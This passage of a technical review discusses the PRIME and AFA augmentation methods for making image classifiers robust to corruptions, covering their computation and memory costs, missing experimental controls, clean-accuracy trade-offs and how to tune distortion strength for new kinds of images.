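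Vaish and colleagues also describe the images with added waves as adversarial. They made 100 altered versions of each of three photographs with several methods and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. AFA's versions were spread out much like those of an attack computed to fool the network, and unlike PRIME's. With only three photographs, the plot is more an illustration than a test. Unlike such an attack, AFA also doesn't use the network's errors to choose its waves.

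### Waves or more training?

AFA's cost is easy to state. The table gives Vaish and colleagues' measurements as multiples of ordinary training.

| Training | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2 | 1.62 |
| AugMix with JSD loss | 3 | 2.66 |
| PRIME | 1 | 2.50 |
| PRIME and AFA | 2 | 3.06 |

Adding AFA to PRIME doubles the computation and raises memory use by 22%. The computation column seems to count only the network's own arithmetic, leaving out PRIME's filters and sine waves, which also take computation.

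PRIME and PRIME with AFA both trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, but AFA's second branch meant that the second network processed twice as many images. Half of those images were photographs altered only by stripes from the Fourier-basis noise, while an average PRIME image contains only 25% of the original. Either difference could raise accuracy. A control run with plain photographs in the second branch would separate these effects from that of the noise, but Vaish and colleagues didn't include one.

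Some of AFA's other results suggest that the missing control is important. On the ResNet-50, AFA improves PRIME by 2.4 points on clean images, 2.0 on the new photographs of ImageNet-v2, 2.4 on the artistic images of ImageNet-R and 3.0 on 3D Common Corruptions. These similar gains suggest that the network is better trained in general. Only ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar show a much larger improvement than clean images.

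The fine-tuned PRIME network from Modas and colleagues allows a rough comparison with PRIME plus AFA at equal computation. If its starting network was trained for the usual 90 epochs, the 100 epochs of fine-tuning brought the total to 190, close to the equivalent of 180 epochs for PRIME plus AFA.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, from scratch | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 38.5 |
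| PRIME and AFA, from scratch | 74.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 40.9 |
| PRIME, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 55.0 | 49.6 | 42.2 |

Fine-tuning with PRIME alone does better than PRIME with AFA on everything except ImageNet-C-bar. PRIME can therefore reach the same accuracy on ImageNet-C without the waves. This doesn't prove that the waves are useless there, because the two procedures differ in other ways, including the learning rate.

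ImageNet-C-bar is the one test where AFA keeps a clear lead, but two of its ten corruptions are sine waves. The fine-tuned PRIME network scores 41.9% and 26.9% on these. If training on waves raised both scores to 74.5% (the clean accuracy of PRIME with AFA), the average over all ten corruptions would rise by 8.0 points, slightly more than AFA's actual gain of 7.8 over PRIME trained from scratch. The two wave corruptions probably don't account for the whole gain, because Vaish and colleagues also report large improvements on plasma noise, which is not a regular wave. But the average isn't evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions until someone recalculates it without those two.

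The Tiny ImageNet experiment comes closest to a proper control, because there Vaish and colleagues also trained PRIME with the JSD loss, which also takes extra computation. Adding AFA to PRIME raises a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 39.7% to 41.1%, about the same as the 41.2% that PRIME reaches with the JSD loss. The JSD loss normally needs three images per step and AFA needs two, so AFA takes less computation.

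Combining PRIME with AFA gives 43.0%, 1.8 points more than PRIME with the JSD loss. This is the best evidence that waves help PRIME in a way that more computation doesn't. When AFA uses the JSD loss without PRIME, the network processes one clean image and two with waves. If the combination also uses three images, the gain requires no additional passes through the network. But the gain is small, and repeated runs may differ by as much, since Vaish and colleagues list the ordinary Tiny ImageNet network at 23.9% in one table and 25.9% in another.

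The results for AugMix are more favorable to AFA. On the ResNet-50, AugMix with the JSD loss takes three times the computation of ordinary training and scores 43.4% on ImageNet-C. AugMix with AFA and no JSD loss takes twice the computation and scores 49.1%, so extra computation alone doesn't produce the gain, at least on this schedule. Longer training can narrow the gap, however. Vaish and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix alone for 180 epochs did better on most corruptions than one trained with AugMix and AFA for 90, which they attribute to the difference in training time.

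### Later work

A limited search found no independent replication of PRIME with AFA, so the evidence for the combination comes from a single group. Yang and colleagues left both PRIME and AFA out of their main comparisons.

*Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) adds AFA to nnU-Net, a standard system for outlining structures in medical scans, and applies it to MRI. As in the original method, each training step uses one image with waves and one without. This is a stricter setting for AFA than PRIME because nnU-Net's eight default augmentations already include Gaussian noise and blur, so the waves would have to offer something that ordinary noise doesn't.

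Wiemann and colleagues train on clean and noisy images in separate epochs, with one noisy epoch in every five, rather than sending them through separate branches. To keep the switch from disrupting training, they scale the noisy updates to 0.4 times the typical size of the last clean ones. The method needs no second copy of the image and doesn't change training time, and they report better accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Because they use impulse or Gaussian noise, both of which are ImageNet-C corruptions, their scores on that benchmark aren't directly comparable with AFA's. Running the same schedule with waves instead of noise would test AFA's idea without doubling the computation.

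## What does PRIME cost in clean accuracy, computation and tuning?

PRIME often makes a classifier slightly less accurate on clean photographs, and creating the altered images takes extra time and memory. Anyone who applies PRIME to a new kind of image must also choose how strong the distortions should be, which affects both clean accuracy and robustness.

### Stronger and weaker distortions

Modas and colleagues tested the effect of strength with a single multiplier, α, which scales the σ of every filter, warp and color map:

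$$\hat\sigma = \alpha\,\sigma$$

At α = 1, PRIME uses its published settings. At α = 0.2, the random coefficients are typically a fifth as large. Modas and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 for each value of α, with 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10 and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. To save computation, they trained for 30 epochs and left out the JSD loss.

Accuracy on corrupted images peaked at a distortion strength of about α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about α = 1 on ImageNet-100. Raising α toward the peak improved this accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. Raising it past the peak lowered both slightly. The ImageNet-100 peak is a rough estimate because each α tested there was about 1.6 times the previous one.

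The decline above the peak may be gentle for two reasons, though nobody has tested either. PRIME clips the output of every transformation to the range from 0 to 1, so once a filter has pushed most pixels to black or white, making it stronger changes little. The final blend also contains some of the original photograph, however strong the distortions are.

Choosing distortion strengths by eye gave values about five times too high on CIFAR-10. In 30-epoch runs, weaker distortions improved both clean and corruption accuracy, so PRIME may be able to do better than its main CIFAR-10 results. But the networks in the main experiments trained for 100 epochs, and longer training might favor stronger distortions.

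Whether a person can recognize an altered picture doesn't always match whether a network learns much from it. The two agreed on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that PRIME uses the same filter size and strength on both datasets. A 3×3 filter spans 9% of the width of a CIFAR image but only 1.3% of a 224-pixel ImageNet image, so it can damage much larger parts of the subject on CIFAR.

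A single multiplier also can't show which transformation was too strong. At α = 0.2, the color maps, with the ten waves used on CIFAR, change a typical pixel by only about one grey level out of 255. The best settings for CIFAR-10 might combine weaker filters with full-strength color maps. Testing this would require sweeping each transformation's strength separately.

### Why clean accuracy falls more in some experiments

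The change in clean accuracy ranges from a gain of 1.7 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how many of the classifier's future images will be corrupted. If PRIME lowers clean accuracy by $c$ points and raises corruption accuracy by $g$ points, it gives more correct answers overall when the share of corrupted images is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet, PRIME lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.5 points and raises it on corrupted images by 10.0 points. The gain outweighs the loss if more than 26% of images (3.5 / 13.5) are corrupted, assuming that the corrupted images are about as difficult as the benchmark's and that all errors matter equally.

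The table compares PRIME with ordinary training in each experiment. All the networks trained from scratch except the two marked as fine-tuned.

| Dataset and network | Results from | JSD loss | Clean | Corrupted | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | Yes | -0.8 | +15.8 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Vaish and colleagues | No | +0.2 | +16.1 | None |
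| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | Yes | +1.7 | +16.3 | None |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Vaish and colleagues | No | -2.8 | +17.9 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, CCT | Vaish and colleagues | No | -1.7 | +13.7 | 11% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | No | -0.9 | +19.1 | 5% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | Yes | -2.1 | +21.9 | 9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Vaish and colleagues | No | -2.9 | +10.7 | 21% |
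| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Vaish and colleagues | No | -3.5 | +10.0 | 26% |
| ImageNet, CCT | Vaish and colleagues | No | -2.8 | +10.2 | 22% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Modas and colleagues | No | +0.9 | +15.8 | None |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Modas and colleagues | Yes | -0.8 | +17.2 | 4% |

Only some of the possible causes have been tested separately, including the JSD loss. This loss lowers PRIME's clean accuracy by 1.2 points on ImageNet-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet, but it raises AugMix's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 88.0% to 88.7%. Perhaps training a network to give consistent answers helps when the images are mildly altered but makes it ignore useful detail when they are heavily altered. On Tiny ImageNet, though, PRIME's clean accuracy is almost the same with the loss (63.2%) as without it (63.1%).

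On full ImageNet, adding the JSD loss to PRIME lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises corruption accuracy by 1.4 points. By the formula above, this is worthwhile only if about 55% or more of the images will be corrupted.

The choice of primitives has a smaller effect on clean accuracy. In the ImageNet-100 ablation by Modas and colleagues, which left out the JSD loss, ordinary training reached 88.0% on clean images. Filters alone lowered this to 87.3%, warps to 87.0% and color maps to 86.9%. All three together gave 87.1%, so the losses are not additive. Filters and warps without color maps lost the least, reaching 87.7%, and raised corruption accuracy by 14.8 points. That pair could suit someone who doesn't expect much noise, although such small differences in clean accuracy may be due to chance.

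The effect of the dataset is harder to isolate. The ResNet-18 that Vaish and colleagues trained lost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size and ten times as many classes. The number of classes may matter, because more classes may require finer distinctions and PRIME disturbs fine detail, but the loss on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was only half a point. Training time could instead explain the difference between the CIFAR results, since the CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs and the CIFAR-100 network for 100.

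On CIFAR-100, the two groups found opposite effects of PRIME on clean accuracy. Both trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, but PRIME raised Modas and colleagues' accuracy from 76.7% to 78.4% and lowered Vaish and colleagues' from 78.3% to 75.5%. The JSD loss, which only Modas and colleagues used here, might explain the difference, but they report no CIFAR-100 run without it. Small training details also matter. An earlier version of the PRIME paper reports 93.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and the later version reports 94.2%, a difference larger than the drop in accuracy from PRIME in the later version.

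On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy and the smaller ResNet-18 lost 2.9, even though larger networks have more capacity to learn both clean and distorted images. ResNet-50 may have needed more than 90 epochs to benefit from its extra capacity. CCT lost slightly less than either, but it has a different design and was also trained with Mixup and CutMix, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

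The largest difference in clean accuracy is between fine-tuning and training from scratch, but fine-tuning also involved more training and a lower learning rate. Someone who already has a trained network can still reasonably start from it, because fine-tuning is the only ImageNet procedure in which PRIME improved on the ordinary network's clean accuracy. For those who train from scratch, AFA can recover some of the lost accuracy but doubles the network computation.

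### Time and memory

On ImageNet-100, Modas and colleagues found that PRIME increased training time by 27% over standard training, compared with 20% for AugMix.

Vaish and colleagues give very different figures for computation, at 1 times ordinary training for PRIME and 3 times for AugMix. They counted arithmetic operations, apparently only those inside the network, whereas Modas and colleagues measured elapsed time, which includes the time spent making the altered images. PRIME's count is 1 because it feeds the network one image per photograph, as ordinary training does. AugMix's count is 3 because its JSD loss needs three passes through the network. Modas and colleagues almost certainly timed AugMix without that loss, since three passes would take much more than 1.2 times as long.

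How much PRIME lengthens training also depends on the network and the computer. Making a PRIME image takes the same work whatever network will process it, so if a larger network took twice as long per image, PRIME would lengthen training by about 14% instead of 27%. A computer that prepares the next images while the network trains on the current ones could avoid some of this delay, but a slow processor could increase it.

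Nobody has published a training time for PRIME with the JSD loss. A rough estimate is 3.5 times the ordinary training time, counting three passes through the network plus 0.27 times the ordinary training time for each of two altered images. That is a lot of extra training time for 1.4 points of corruption accuracy on ImageNet, especially as clean accuracy falls.

Memory may be a more immediate limit. Vaish and colleagues found that PRIME needs 2.50 times as much memory as ordinary training, even without the JSD loss. Most of the extra memory seems to be used to make the augmented images. Adding AugMix's operations to AFA raises memory use from 1.62 to 1.83 times that of ordinary training, while adding PRIME raises it to 3.06 times.

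The color maps are a likely cause, since Modas and colleagues had to limit the number of sine waves to save memory. A batch of 256 color images at 224×224 pixels contains about 38.5 million values, or 0.15 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. A program that calculates 20 waves for every value before adding them up needs about 3 gigabytes, and one that does the same with 500 waves needs about 77. Adding the waves one at a time would take little memory but might be slower. The figure of 2.50 may therefore depend more on how the code is written than on what the method requires.

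### Fresh or stored images

PRIME normally creates a new altered version of each image every time the network trains on it. Users can avoid most of that computation by making a few altered copies before training and reusing them. Modas and colleagues tested this by adding one to ten stored copies of each training image to the originals.

They shortened the training to keep the number of updates to the network equal. With four stored copies of each photograph, the dataset is five times as large, so 100 epochs become 20. The network sees each original photograph and each stored copy 20 times. None of these networks used the JSD loss.

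| Altered images | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Four stored copies per photograph | 88.8 | 67.2 |
| New copies throughout training | 89.3 | 68.8 |

Training with four stored distorted copies of each image came within 0.5 points of using fresh ones on CIFAR-10 and within 1.6 on ImageNet-100. Adding more copies on ImageNet-100 improved results only slowly. Even a single stored copy gave about 65% there, above AugMix's 60.7% with the JSD loss. Most of PRIME's benefit evidently doesn't depend on showing the network a new distortion every time.

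The experiment also changes the share of unaltered photographs, which make up 20% of training images with four stored copies but almost none when copies are generated fresh. The gap may therefore come partly from training on fewer altered images rather than from repeating the same ones. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet-100 however many copies were stored. With one stored copy, half the training images are unaltered, but the ImageNet-100 network was about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than a network trained the ordinary way. Including the original photographs therefore doesn't seem to prevent PRIME's loss of accuracy on clean images.

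Storing four transformed copies of each image instead of generating 100 cuts the work of generating them by 96%. This would reduce PRIME's extra training time from 27% to about 1%, not counting the time needed to read the larger dataset from disk. Storing copies is especially useful when training many networks on the same data, because the networks can all share them.

The drawback is storage, since four copies of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take about 720 gigabytes as uncompressed 224-pixel images. JPEG files would be much smaller, but compression could remove some of the fine grain that the color maps create. For large datasets, generating new images during training is usually simpler if the extra 27% is acceptable. Modas and colleagues consider DeepAugment's image-to-image networks too computationally demanding to run during training, so in practice its images have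 to be made in advance.

### Settings for a new kind of image

The published settings cover 32-pixel and 224-pixel photographs of everyday subjects. For other images, the user needs to choose the size and strength of the filters, the highest frequency of the warps, and the highest frequency and strength of the color maps. The number of color waves to calculate at once depends mainly on available memory. Three chains of three steps are a reasonable default, since AugMix's results changed little with the number or length of its chains.

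The warps are the easiest to adapt because the formulas from Petrini and colleagues give a range of strengths for any image width. For a 512-pixel image with a maximum frequency of 10, the variance should be above about 0.0000005 and well below 0.0026. There is no such rule for the filters. A 3×3 filter spans only 0.3% of the width of a 1,024-pixel scan, so it would change overall brightness and the finest detail but not broader structures. A larger filter could alter them too, but its strength would need more careful adjustment.

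Clean validation accuracy can't be the only guide to distortion strength. Below the peak in the α experiment, clean accuracy was highest with the weakest distortions, so tuning for clean accuracy alone would mean hardly using PRIME.

Looking at the altered images is an easy way to find an upper limit. The user can arrange them in a grid, with strength increasing along one axis and smoothness along the other, as Modas and colleagues did. It is better to ask people who have not seen the originals to name the subject, because a badly damaged picture is easier to recognize if you already know what it shows.

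*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to estimate how much a distortion damages the information in an image. It uses these estimates to make training labels less confident for heavily altered images, but they could also help set how strongly PRIME transforms images.

Earlier experiments on human vision provided the most direct evidence by measuring how often people recognize images at different levels of distortion. Such data exist for rotation, contrast, noise, blur and hidden areas, but not for four of the adjustable operations in TrivialAugment. PRIME's random filters and color maps would probably need new experiments.

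Another method used the accuracy of a classifier that had not trained on the distortions. This is quick, but it would be misleading as a limit for PRIME, because PRIME should train on distortions that make the classifier fail but leave the subject recognizable to people.

Siedel and colleagues also tried five measures of image similarity, using 500 pairs of images at each strength. Some agreed fairly well with human vision or classifier accuracy for geometric changes, and others worked better for color changes. None was reliable for every type of change, so the researchers left them out of their training experiments.

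However, better estimates of damage may not lead to better networks. When Siedel and colleagues adjusted the labels for TrivialAugment, any gains were within the variation between runs. The most aggressive adjustment lowered corruption accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 31.0% to 26.4%. Adjusted labels helped with single types of distortion, such as erasing parts of the image. PRIME mixes several types, as TrivialAugment does, so it may also gain little from softer labels.

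The most useful test is to train with several strengths and measure accuracy on corrupted images that the final evaluation won't use. For photographs, ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions serve this purpose, though they resemble the main 15. For a medical scanner or a factory camera, the user could collect real poor-quality images or simulate known faults, and reserve other kinds of fault for the final test.

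A sensible range for α is 0.1 to 2, which includes the peaks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Short runs are enough to narrow it down. Among settings with similar corruption accuracy, the weakest is usually best because it tends to preserve more clean accuracy. If time allows, the next step is to vary the filters separately, since they contribute most of the robustness. Short runs may favor weak distortions, so training one full-length network at about twice the chosen strength is a useful check.

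Someone with no corrupted images can still use the strongest setting that leaves the subject recognizable. On CIFAR-10 this setting was about five times too strong, yet PRIME raised corruption accuracy by 15.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points.
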